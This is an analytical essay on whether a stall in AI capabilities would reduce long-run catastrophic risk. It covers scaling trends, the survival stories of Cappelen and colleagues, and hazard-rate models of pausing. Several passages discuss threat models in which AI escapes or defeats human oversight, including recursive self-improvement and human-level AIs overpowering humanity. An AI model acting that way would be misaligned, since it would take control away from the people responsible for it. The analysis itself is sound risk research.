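# Whether a plateau in AI capabilities would lower long-run catastrophic risk

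## What a plateau would be, and where AI progress stands

A plateau in AI capabilities, or a stall, is a period of years in which the most capable AI systems stop gaining important new abilities, whatever the reason. No plateau is under way in late 2026. If one comes, it might prevent the worst dangers of AI, only postpone them, or reduce them by an amount that depends on what people do with the time. Some people who expect a plateau conclude that it will prevent these dangers and that nobody needs to spend much effort on them now.

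People in the field call the most capable systems of the day the frontier. At present these are large neural networks, programs with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers tune the parameters first on enormous amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Under this method, the current paradigm, models get predictably better on average as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Because of them, developers have more than quadrupled the computing power of frontier training every year since 2010. But scaling laws are patterns in past data. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, points out that nothing guarantees further scaling will keep producing useful gains.

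### Stall, slowdown, pause

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a future in which AI progress stalls from one in which it slows. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 are roughly as capable as those of 2025. They can do some tasks in moments that take a person hours, but they make things up and need someone to prompt them, check their work and supply context. If progress slows, systems keep improving, but in smaller steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that uses the same scenarios, compares each to a historical case. Its example of a stall is passenger aircraft, which got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Its example of a slowdown is antibiotic discovery, which flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed because researchers had already found the drugs that were easiest to discover.

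The difference between a slowdown and a plateau matters a lot for risk. Dangerous abilities still arrive during a slowdown, though later and with more notice, while a plateau prevents new ones from arriving until it ends.

A pause is a halt that somebody chooses and can usually reverse. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both say they suspended parts of their training for some weeks that summer. Frontier AI capabilities continued to advance despite these pauses.

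### Why progress stops decides what keeps growing

Developers could run short of money or computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to doubt that physical limits will constrain training before 2030. At current growth rates, the largest training runs that year would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and the United States is probably building enough power capacity for runs of about 10 gigawatts. Chip production could support models trained with 100,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, while the present trend requires only 10,000 times. Continued investment is less certain. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as the scaling laws implied, so a better model is not always worth paying for. If funding ran out, the stock of chips would no longer grow quickly, but researchers would keep looking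 for more efficient methods on existing hardware.

Training data could run short instead. The public internet holds very roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the largest training sets are already approaching that. Video could supply a hundred to a thousand times more, although a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate their own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, errors may compound from one generation of models to the next. During a data shortage, chip factories would keep running, at least until investors lost patience, and computing power would accumulate with no good use. Unused resources of this kind are called an overhang, and they can speed up progress once it resumes.

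A third possibility is that the current method reaches its limit and nobody finds a better one. Some experts think that current systems work mostly by sophisticated memorisation, which would make such a limit likely, but Hobbs and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this. More of the other inputs could keep growing during a plateau caused by a shortage of ideas than during any other kind. Chips, data and budgets might all grow for years, and a single discovery could then put them to use at once.

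Finally, a law or treaty might forbid further development. Strictly, this would be a pause rather than a plateau because people chose it, although capabilities would look just as flat from outside. What could still grow in the meantime would depend on the wording. A cap on the size of training runs would let chip production and small experiments continue, while a limit on chips would stop hardware growth but not theoretical research.

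Progress in the first phase of training has arguably stalled already without causing a plateau in capabilities. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures for perplexity, a measure of how well its models predict text after that phase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noticed little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The models still became far more capable over those years, and he credits almost all of the improvement to the later phases of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the flat stretch may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data. A stall in one input is therefore not enough to show that capabilities will stall.

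Whatever caused a plateau, people would keep putting existing systems to new uses, so the amount of AI in use could grow even if capabilities stayed flat. In the stall that Hobbs and colleagues describe, AI continues to spread and people continue to develop applications for it. The price of using AI could keep falling too. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* relays an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, that a given level of performance gets about 13 times cheaper each year. Epoch measured this on a single test of graduate-level science questions, with direct data only from 2023 onwards. Some of the fall presumably came from better models, so it might slow in a stall, especially one in which ideas had run out. Epoch also estimated how many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could soon exist. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,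 put the upper bound at nearly 2 billion, assuming the agents run on cheap models.

### A stall in everything, or a gap in something

The word "plateau" also conflates two quite different predictions. In a 2023 essay, Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), argued that a plateau in language models would be little reason to relax about AI in general. In June 2026 he added a note saying that he stood by the argument but regretted the word for that reason.

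Byrnes's example was chess. Chess engines are still improving, and the 2026 version of Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, yet nobody expects a chess engine to take over the world. Byrnes had meant that language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while still lacking the abilities a system needs to transform the world. That could be called a plateau in the sense that a chess engine would always score 50% on an exam that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, however strong its chess became. Byrnes now thinks the label was a mistake.

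If every ability stops improving, the dangers that depend on better AI will not arise while the plateau lasts. If AI permanently lacks some ability but keeps improving at everything else, the risk depends on whether a catastrophe requires that ability.

There is some evidence of a gap at the moment between AI performance on work a computer can check and on more open-ended work. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, added more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results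 alongside continued exponential gains on work that a computer can check. One would expect this pattern from reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

It is unclear whether the gap is permanent. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. However, on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, so a weakness found in one year's tests may be gone by the next.

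### Where progress stands in late 2026

The most convenient single measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By Epoch's estimate, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, around the time developers began building models that reason at length before answering. It stayed close to that trend through September 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first place. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the best score from 169 to 174, a gain of five points in about two months, compared with the two or three expected from the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed it above the trend but noted that it was only one data point. By early December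 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful.

METR thinks that AI progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there and reported on 5 November that the company's capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the increase to AI models that help with the research, and they saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. These details come from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, and one sceptic complained that the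 report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Sceptics also cite data. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop by which AI improves itself would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relayed a finding from Stanford's long-running study of AI that scaling is hitting limits. None of this amounts to a plateau, though. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and the perplexity figures illustrate how abilities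 can rise while one form of scaling stalls.

These comparisons also depend on how AI progress is measured. To say that it is speeding up or levelling off, we need a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no such scale exists for AI. Test scores can rank models, but a small gain in score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. If he is right, the claim that the pace of progress has doubled is weaker than it sounds, and so would be any future claim that it had halved. Rankings are still useful evidence, because when new models keep beating all the old ones across many tests, a plateau has probably not begun.

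The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats four outcomes as plausible by 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates to roughly human level across most abilities. Hobbs and colleagues, who developed these OECD scenarios, declined to attach probabilities to them, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote in autumn 2026 that the explosion of AI-driven progress would seemingly come in 2027 after all. The OECD scenarios rely on evidence up to October 2025, and capabilities have risen a good deal since then, so a stall that began now would leave AI at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues had in mind.

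### What the answer depends on

In this debate, a catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away its control over its own future. Humanity could recover from a lesser disaster.

The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a particular month or year, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year gives a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe over a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

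State risk builds up with the time spent in a situation, as it does for a person standing in an open field during a thunderstorm. Step risk, sometimes called transition risk, comes from moving to a new level of capability. Waiting longer before the move doesn't add to step risk and may reduce it, as waiting for traffic to thin makes a road safer to cross. During a plateau, nobody takes the next step, but state risk from existing systems keeps accumulating.

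Whether a stall would make the world safer in the long run then comes down to four quantities:

1. What safety work achieves per year of waiting, meaning how much a year of research and lawmaking reduces the step risk when the step finally comes.
2. The hazard rate while capability stands still. This depends on the level at which progress stopped, and on how cheap and widespread the systems become afterwards.
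3. How abruptly progress resumes. A large overhang could compress years of development into months and leave little time to test what had been prepared.
4. Whether progress resumes at all. If it never does, preparations for stronger systems turn out to have been unnecessary and the speed of resumption is irrelevant. Only the hazard of the existing systems remains, for as long as people go on using them.

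## The argument that a stall removes the danger

People who expect a stall and therefore dismiss the danger are reasoning roughly like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would require extremely powerful AI.
2. Progress will stop before anyone builds AI that powerful.
3. So there will be no AI catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The strong form of premise 2 is that nobody will ever build such systems. The weak form is that nobody will build them for a long time, which implies only that there will be no catastrophe soon. People who hold the weak form usually conclude that governments and researchers should attend to other things first.

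### "Not soon"

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, makes the weak form of the argument. It argues that AI with general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board, "seems remote", so there is "plenty of time" to work out how to align anything smarter. In the meantime, it argues, policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It also repeats a remark, attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, comparing worry about existential risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

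The commentary concedes that safety measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence, and that research on today's misaligned models should continue, partly because it might give clues about later ones. So its disagreement with people who worry about AI is mostly about when to start safety measures.

Part of the case for "remote" has weakened. In July 2025 the author saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician, but OpenAI's 2026 figures for its own research agents now provide some. The case also draws on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which holds up better. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But a researcher can consistently believe that current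 approaches will fall short and that another method will succeed within fifteen years.

Even if powerful AI is decades away, postponing alignment work makes sense only if starting late is nearly as good as starting early. This holds in the Mars comparison, because a Martian population would grow slowly and in plain view. But if alignment takes twenty years of research and the first clear sign of powerful AI comes two years before it arrives, anyone who waits for the sign will start eighteen years too late, however distant the danger was when they decided to wait.

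### "Never"

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat the strong form as one of four ways humanity might survive AI. They begin with an argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, one of these premises has to be false. There are four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
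- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. This would be a pause, though a permanent one.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a horizon of a few thousand years, which makes a technical plateau a far bolder prediction than a stall. A fifty-year pause in progress would not be a technical plateau in their sense. Some sceptics argue that planning abilities cannot come from scaling language models, or that human-written data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these points may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few millennia.

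Cappelen and colleagues take a more principled argument for the strong form from the philosopher David Chalmers. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities that don't add up to a single quantity. If so, it may not make sense to speak of a series of ever more intelligent machines. Lewis's doubts about measuring AI progress are similar. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that a mind could think the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster. That mind would be superior in an obvious sense, whether or not intelligence is one quantity.

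Cappelen and colleagues raise three objections to the technical plateau:

1. **AI could improve AI.** Once systems are roughly as good as people at AI research, they can help to build better systems, and each improvement speeds up the next. This might lead to exponential growth. It might also not, if improvements get harder to find faster than the researchers get better, and Naam's calculation that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself is a reason for doubt.
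2. **Superintelligence may be unnecessary.** Millions of human-level AIs that run much of the economy and many weapons systems could come into conflict with humanity and win. On this view even a permanent stall is dangerous if it comes at about human level.
3. **Human-level AI seems to be on its way.** Scaling laws have predicted many of the gains so far, and models have gained new abilities as developers trained them with more computing power.

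A stall would weaken the third objection most. If progress stopped tomorrow, the scaling laws would no longer be much evidence that human-level AI was close. But the strong form would still require that nobody finds another route to it for thousands of years, and a decade or two of flat capabilities would be weak evidence for that.

### A definition that does a lot of work

Cappelen and colleagues make it true by definition that a catastrophe requires extremely powerful AI. By "extremely powerful" they mean having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and they use "technical plateau" in a sense strong enough to rule out destruction by terrorists who misuse AI as well as by AI that escapes control. So if a terrorist group killed everyone with the help of a model no better than those of 2026, there would have been no technical plateau in their sense, even if measured capabilities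 had not improved for decades.

They mention that if the AI in such a case only slightly strengthened a group that was already very dangerous, one could say that something other than AI destroyed humanity. That changes only how the deaths are classified.

A sceptic who points to slowing benchmarks means a plateau only in the ordinary, weaker sense, which makes premise 1 an empirical claim that could be false. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that a technical plateau would leave one kind of danger in place. Some risks build up as people use AI throughout politics, the economy and the military, until an otherwise manageable shock brings down the weakened system. She compares this to a financial crisis in which banks held less and less cash in reserve, could still borrow from one another when they ran short, and looked sound until they passed a tipping point.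 These risks can build up without AI getting any better, as long as people use it more.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that their framework can handle this case. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough to do so, so no technical plateau would have occurred. This is consistent but doesn't help the sceptic, because under this definition nobody can tell from capabilities alone that a technical plateau has begun. They would also have to know that nothing people ever do with the existing systems will end in disaster.

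### What the plateau contributes to the odds

Cappelen and colleagues use the four stories to estimate P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. They count as destruction extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out cases where AI merely holds political power, so their "doom" is narrower than catastrophe as used so far.

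Humanity is lost only if all four stories fail. The probability of that is the chance that the technical plateau fails, times the chance that a ban fails if the plateau has failed, and so on. The table gives their example probabilities of each story succeeding if the earlier ones have failed. The final column, which is not theirs, shows the result for someone who gives a technical plateau no chance.

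| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom) without a technical plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 24% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

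Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and that P(doom) is at least about 5%. If you give the two plateaus together an 80% chance, you still have to believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working to keep P(doom) below 5% (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). So an 80% chance of never facing powerful AI doesn't make the risk negligible unless you are also fairly optimistic that we would survive powerful AI if it arrived.

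These figures are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and critics disagree about whether they are too high or too low. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks the method overestimates doom because it overlooks some ways to survive, such as many superhuman AIs keeping one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that because of how the layers depend on one another, someone with no idea how likely each story is should arrive at a higher number than one might first expect. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the other premise. He argues that nation states have conflicting goals but don't generally want to exterminate each other, and he sees no demonstration that AIs would be different. If he's right,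 the risk is lower whether or not progress stalls.

All of these calculations assume that a technical plateau means complete safety. Without that assumption, P(doom) is *t* × *m* + (1 − *t*) × *d*, where *t* is the chance of a plateau, *m* is the chance that AI causes doom even though its capabilities have stopped improving, and *d* is the chance of doom without a plateau. For the moderate optimist, an *m* of 1% raises P(doom) only from 6.25% to 6.75%. For the strong optimist, it raises P(doom) from 0.01% to 0.91%, about ninety times as much. The more confident someone is in a plateau, the more their overall estimate depends on what existing systems can do. A 1% risk is not extravagant over such a long period, since spread over 3,000 years it is a hazard rate of about one in 300,000 a year. Researchers can partly measure how much harm present systems make possible.

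### If only the date moves

Much of the evidence for a coming stall concerns large language models, so a sceptic is most likely to expect these models to fall short and to have no firm view about what comes after. Byrnes (2023) wrote *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* for this reader. He also expects language models to fall short of "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world.

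Byrnes still worries because he thinks transformative AI will arrive later if language models don't lead to it. He considers it clearly possible because people will eventually be able to run something like the brain's algorithms on computer chips, much faster than a brain does. Writing in 2023, he felt safe in ruling it out for that year and probably for 2024, but not for the next ten or twenty years. The field had changed enormously over the previous ten or twenty, and he thought the same amount of time would be enough for researchers to invent, refine and scale up a technique that did not yet exist. People would still have to align the new kind of AI.

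He also says he would be slightly *less* worried if language models were enough, because he expects their successor to rely much more centrally on reinforcement learning, which he thinks makes AI harder to keep safe. This part of the argument has weakened since 2023, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve language models, so the two possibilities differ less. A sceptic could also reply that an unknown method might be easier to control than the present one, but nobody can say more than "might" about a method that hasn't been invented, and the sceptic would need some reason to think it likely.

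In an online exchange, someone told Byrnes that AI winters, periods when interest and funding collapsed, have lasted as long as thirty years, so continued progress was not guaranteed. Byrnes agreed, but called a guarantee "the wrong threshold". He seems right. If powerful AI carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, a 50% chance that it never arrives would still leave a 10% risk. One would have to be nearly certain of a permanent stall to dismiss the danger on these grounds.

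Even if a stall only delayed the danger, it would give people time to prepare and give everyone alive some extra years before facing it. There would also be some chance that progress never resumed. But humanity would be exposed for longer to whatever harm existing systems can do.

### A worked example

Suppose that without a stall, powerful AI arrives soon and carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Now suppose instead that progress stalls for 20 years, that existing systems have a hazard rate of 0.2% a year during the stall, and that there is a 90% chance that progress resumes afterwards. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. The total risk is

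**1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q* *r*)**

where

- *s* is the chance of a catastrophe at some point during the stall, here 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9%;
- *q* is the chance that progress resumes, here 90%;
- *r* is the step risk when it does.

The first bracket is the chance of getting through the stall, and the second is the chance of getting through what follows, either because progress never resumes or because the step goes well. If twenty years of preparation have halved the step risk to 10%, then *q* *r* is 9%, and the chance of getting through both is 0.961 × 0.91 ≈ 0.874, which leaves a total risk of 12.6%.

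| Scenario | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No stall | 20% |
| Stall, later step carries 10% | 12.6% |
| Stall, later step carries 18.6% | 20% (break-even) |
| Stall, later step still carries 20% | 21.2% |
| Stall, later step carries 25% | 25.5% |
| Stall, progress never resumes | 3.9% |

If the step risk is unchanged, the stall slightly raises the total risk. The 10% chance that progress never resumes lowers the risk by two percentage points, but the danger during the stall adds a little over three. If progress were certain to resume, the total would be 23.1%. A sceptic who cares only about the next twenty years still benefits greatly, because the risk over that period falls from 20% to 3.9%, but delay alone does not help someone who cares about the whole future.

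For the stall to be worth having, preparation has to bring the step risk down only from 20% to a break-even level of 18.6%. This level depends heavily on the hazard rate. At 0.1% a year it is 20.4%, so the stall would help slightly even if nobody learned anything from it. At 1% a year it is 2.4%, and twenty years of safety work would have to remove almost all the danger of the later step. An abrupt return after a large overhang could push the step risk, *r*, up to 25%.

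In these terms, the strong form of the sceptic's argument is that *s* and *q* are both zero. If only *q* is zero, the risk is the 3.9% in the last row, which covers only the first twenty years. If the stall were permanent and the hazard rate stayed the same, the cumulative risk would reach 18% after a century and pass the original 20% after about 112 years.

The formula also leaves out a good deal:

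- It has a constant hazard rate, although cheaper and more widespread systems could raise it and better defences could lower it.
- It fixes the length of the stall in advance and contains no danger after the step, as if humanity were safe once it had got through.
- It has a single number for *r*, where models of safety learning let the step risk fall year by year.
- It treats the three quantities as unrelated. In reality, a serious accident during the stall might frighten governments into passing laws that reduce *r*, while twenty quiet years might leave them less prepared than they are now.
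- It counts only catastrophes caused by AI. As Cappelen and colleagues note, sophisticated AI might make humanity less likely to die in some other way, and a stall would postpone that protection too.

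## Mathematical models of waiting

Whether a plateau lowers long-run risk depends mostly on how the risk from the next advance in capabilities changes in the meantime, which a model with a fixed risk can't show. Economists and philosophers have built models, nearly all based on the same calculation, in which this risk falls as safety research accumulates or rises with the speed at which progress resumes.

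### Adding up hazard

Multiplying yearly chances of survival, as the worked example did, gets awkward when the hazard rate keeps changing. Modellers therefore add up hazard rates instead. The total over a period is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is

**P = 1 − e^(−H)**

where *e* is about 2.718. The formula comes from cutting the period into many tiny slices and multiplying together the chances of surviving each one. A hazard of 0.02 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.24 and a probability of 21%. *H* is not itself a probability and can be greater than 1. A 75% risk, for example, corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

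If progress stops for a time *d* and existing systems carry a hazard rate *w*, the wait adds *d* × *w* to *H*. If nobody learns anything and nothing else changes in that time, this is the only effect, so the stall makes the world more dangerous.

Learning can make up for this. Let *A* be the hazard that still lies ahead when progress resumes, and *k* the fraction of it that safety research removes each year. Waiting a little longer costs *w* and saves *k* × *A*, so it pays as long as

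**k × A > w**

Each year of research leaves less danger for the next year to remove, while the harm from waiting another year stays the same. So there is usually a best time to proceed, when the benefit of waiting has fallen to match the harm. Damon Binder reached essentially this result in a 2021 model. As Bostrom (2026) summarises it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has dropped to the background hazard.

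If the twenty-year stall has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and a step risk of 20% at the end, *A* is about 0.223. Waiting then begins to lower total risk once research removes more than 0.002 ÷ 0.223, or about 0.9%, of the remaining danger a year. This threshold is low only because the assumed danger ahead is about a hundred times as large as the yearly danger of waiting. If existing systems carried a risk of 1% a year instead, the threshold would be 4.5%.

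### If the waiting never ends

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner study the extreme case, in which technology stops advancing for good. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so it would stay at some positive number, *H* would grow without limit, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate in 1924 may have been much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one of them would presumably go wrong.

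On this model, humanity has a long future only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, fast enough for the total hazard over time to stay finite. If better technology is what lowers the rate, then stopping before reaching it eventually leads to catastrophe. The total hazard is the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress therefore lowers the total by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level.

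The abstract of the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticises earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. It argues that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, concludes from the paper that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe" and that slowing down usually raises the risk.

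The guarantee is correct within the model, but it applies over an infinite future. At 0.2% a year, it takes about 350 years for the chance of a catastrophe to reach one half. During a stall of ten or twenty years, the hazard may well be far lower than it would be on the way to a safer state. One participant in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* made this objection by comparing the path to safety to crossing a mountain. If the world is now at a low level of risk and has to climb over a very high peak to reach safety, standing still might be better than climbing. In a model with only state risk, standing still can't be better over an infinite future, but it easily can be over a century.

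A plateau in AI is also much narrower than stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, and they note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help to engineer pathogens may do more for safety than changing the overall pace. During an AI plateau, research on vaccines, outbreak detection and computer security would continue. Such progress matters in their own counterexample, where the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years, whatever happens to technology. Speeding up technology can then turn a finite total hazard into an infinite one, which reduces the chance of survival to zero.

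They don't apply the same formula to a stall, though doing so is easy. If technology stops advancing when the hazard is 0.2% a year, the total risk over all future time is only 0.2%. The formula's safety factor is extremely optimistic, since it cuts the hazard by three quarters in the first year. If protection instead halved the hazard every twenty years, a permanent stall would carry a total risk of about 5.6%. Whether a permanent stall ends in catastrophe therefore depends on whether people keep making existing systems safer.

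The 2024 paper also describes an effect that could make a stall harmful. As a society gets richer, people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate can then rise and later fall as the economy grows, as pollution has done in some countries. Expected growth also strengthens the case for safety spending, because a more valuable future is worth more protection today. If an AI plateau made people expect a poorer future, they would have less reason to spend on safety now. It is unclear how much weight to give this effect, since the paper assumes a planner who balances safety against consumption well, and AI companies in a race don't obviously resemble one.

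### When the danger is in the step

The case for speed is weaker if some of the danger comes from the steps themselves ("step risk"). In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, each risky experiment has its own chance of ending in catastrophe, however many others happen at the same time. Doing ten experiments in one year is therefore as dangerous as doing them over ten years. The risk falls only if experiments are never done, so a permanent stall would avoid step risk altogether, while a temporary one would only postpone the experiments.

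But step hazard may rise more than proportionally with speed. One reason is that if several new systems arrive at once, the same number of people have less time to test each one, and may not notice a problem in one system until the next has been built on top of it. In passages of the newer version that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth increases transition risk in that case. The safest growth rate is then finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

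Suppose that moving at speed *v* produces a step hazard of *c* × *v*ⁿ a month, where *c* is a constant. Covering a fixed distance *D* takes *D*/*v* months, so the total step hazard is *c* × *D* × *v*ⁿ⁻¹. Speed cancels out when *n* = 1, but doubling it doubles the total when *n* = 2. A state hazard of *w* a month adds *w* × *D*/*v*, which falls with speed. For *n* > 1, the combined total is lowest when *v*ⁿ = *w*/(*c*(*n* − 1)), so the safest speed is very low if the state hazard is very small.

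This matters more for stalls than for steady growth, because an overhang can lead to rapid progress after a long wait. Suppose five years of ordinary progress would carry a 20% step risk, and after a stall the field makes the same progress in one year.

| How step hazard depends on speed | Step risk when five years happen in one |
|---|---|
| Proportional (*n* = 1) | 20% |
| Somewhat more than proportional (*n* = 1.5) | 39% |
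| Square of the speed (*n* = 2) | 67% |

Nobody has measured *n*, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they show that safety research during the stall might have to remove most of the danger just to make up for a rushed return.

### A year in which nobody learns anything

The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains the most detailed of these models. The model represents a frontier company that divides its computing power among customers, research into better AI and safety research. It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months.

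The monthly hazard of catastrophe has two parts. State hazard depends on how capable the current system is, and step hazard is proportional to how fast capability is rising. Accumulated safety knowledge scales both down, for later systems as well as the present one. The company's computing power doubles every six months, regardless of how the company uses it. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control, so the model does not cover misuse by people.

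Gan bases his numbers on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. He adopts its judgement that going through these 18 months at full speed carries a 75% risk. He also assumes that half of the danger is state hazard, and that three quarters of it comes after capability passes the halfway mark, in month 15. The last three months are therefore the most dangerous.

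Suppose safety research achieves nothing and the company stops for a year at the start. The first system has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so twelve months of waiting add 0.0282 to *H*. If computing power also stayed constant, the pause would have no other effect on *H*.

It keeps growing during the pause in the model, though. After a year the company has four times as much, which in Gan's scenario doubles the speed of research when it resumes. The company then passes through every later level of capability faster than it would have without the pause, and reaches the final one only about five months late after a twelve-month pause. Spending less time at the dangerous levels reduces the state hazard there, which lowers *H* by 0.201. The net change in *H* is −0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. In this model, a pause can therefore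 lower risk even if nobody learns anything from it.

A later pause leaves the company waiting with a more dangerous system. The hazard saved afterwards changes little with the starting date, but the hazard of waiting grows quickly. The two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and any later start raises the risk. Gan also shows that if state hazard were the same at every level of capability, a pause without learning would always raise the risk.

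The 0.201 can be recalculated from Gan's public formulas, which is reassuring because he states that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and that he checked all the output himself. The main reason to doubt the 4.72 points is that the inputs are judgements, not measurements, as he also says. Changing them one at a time moves the result a lot. Only the first row below is Gan's. The others use his formulas with a single change each.

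| Twelve-month pause at the start, nothing learned | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | −4.7 points |
| Full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75% | −2.7 points |
| Computing power stops growing during the pause | +0.7 points |
| Step hazard rises with the square of the speed | +2.7 points |

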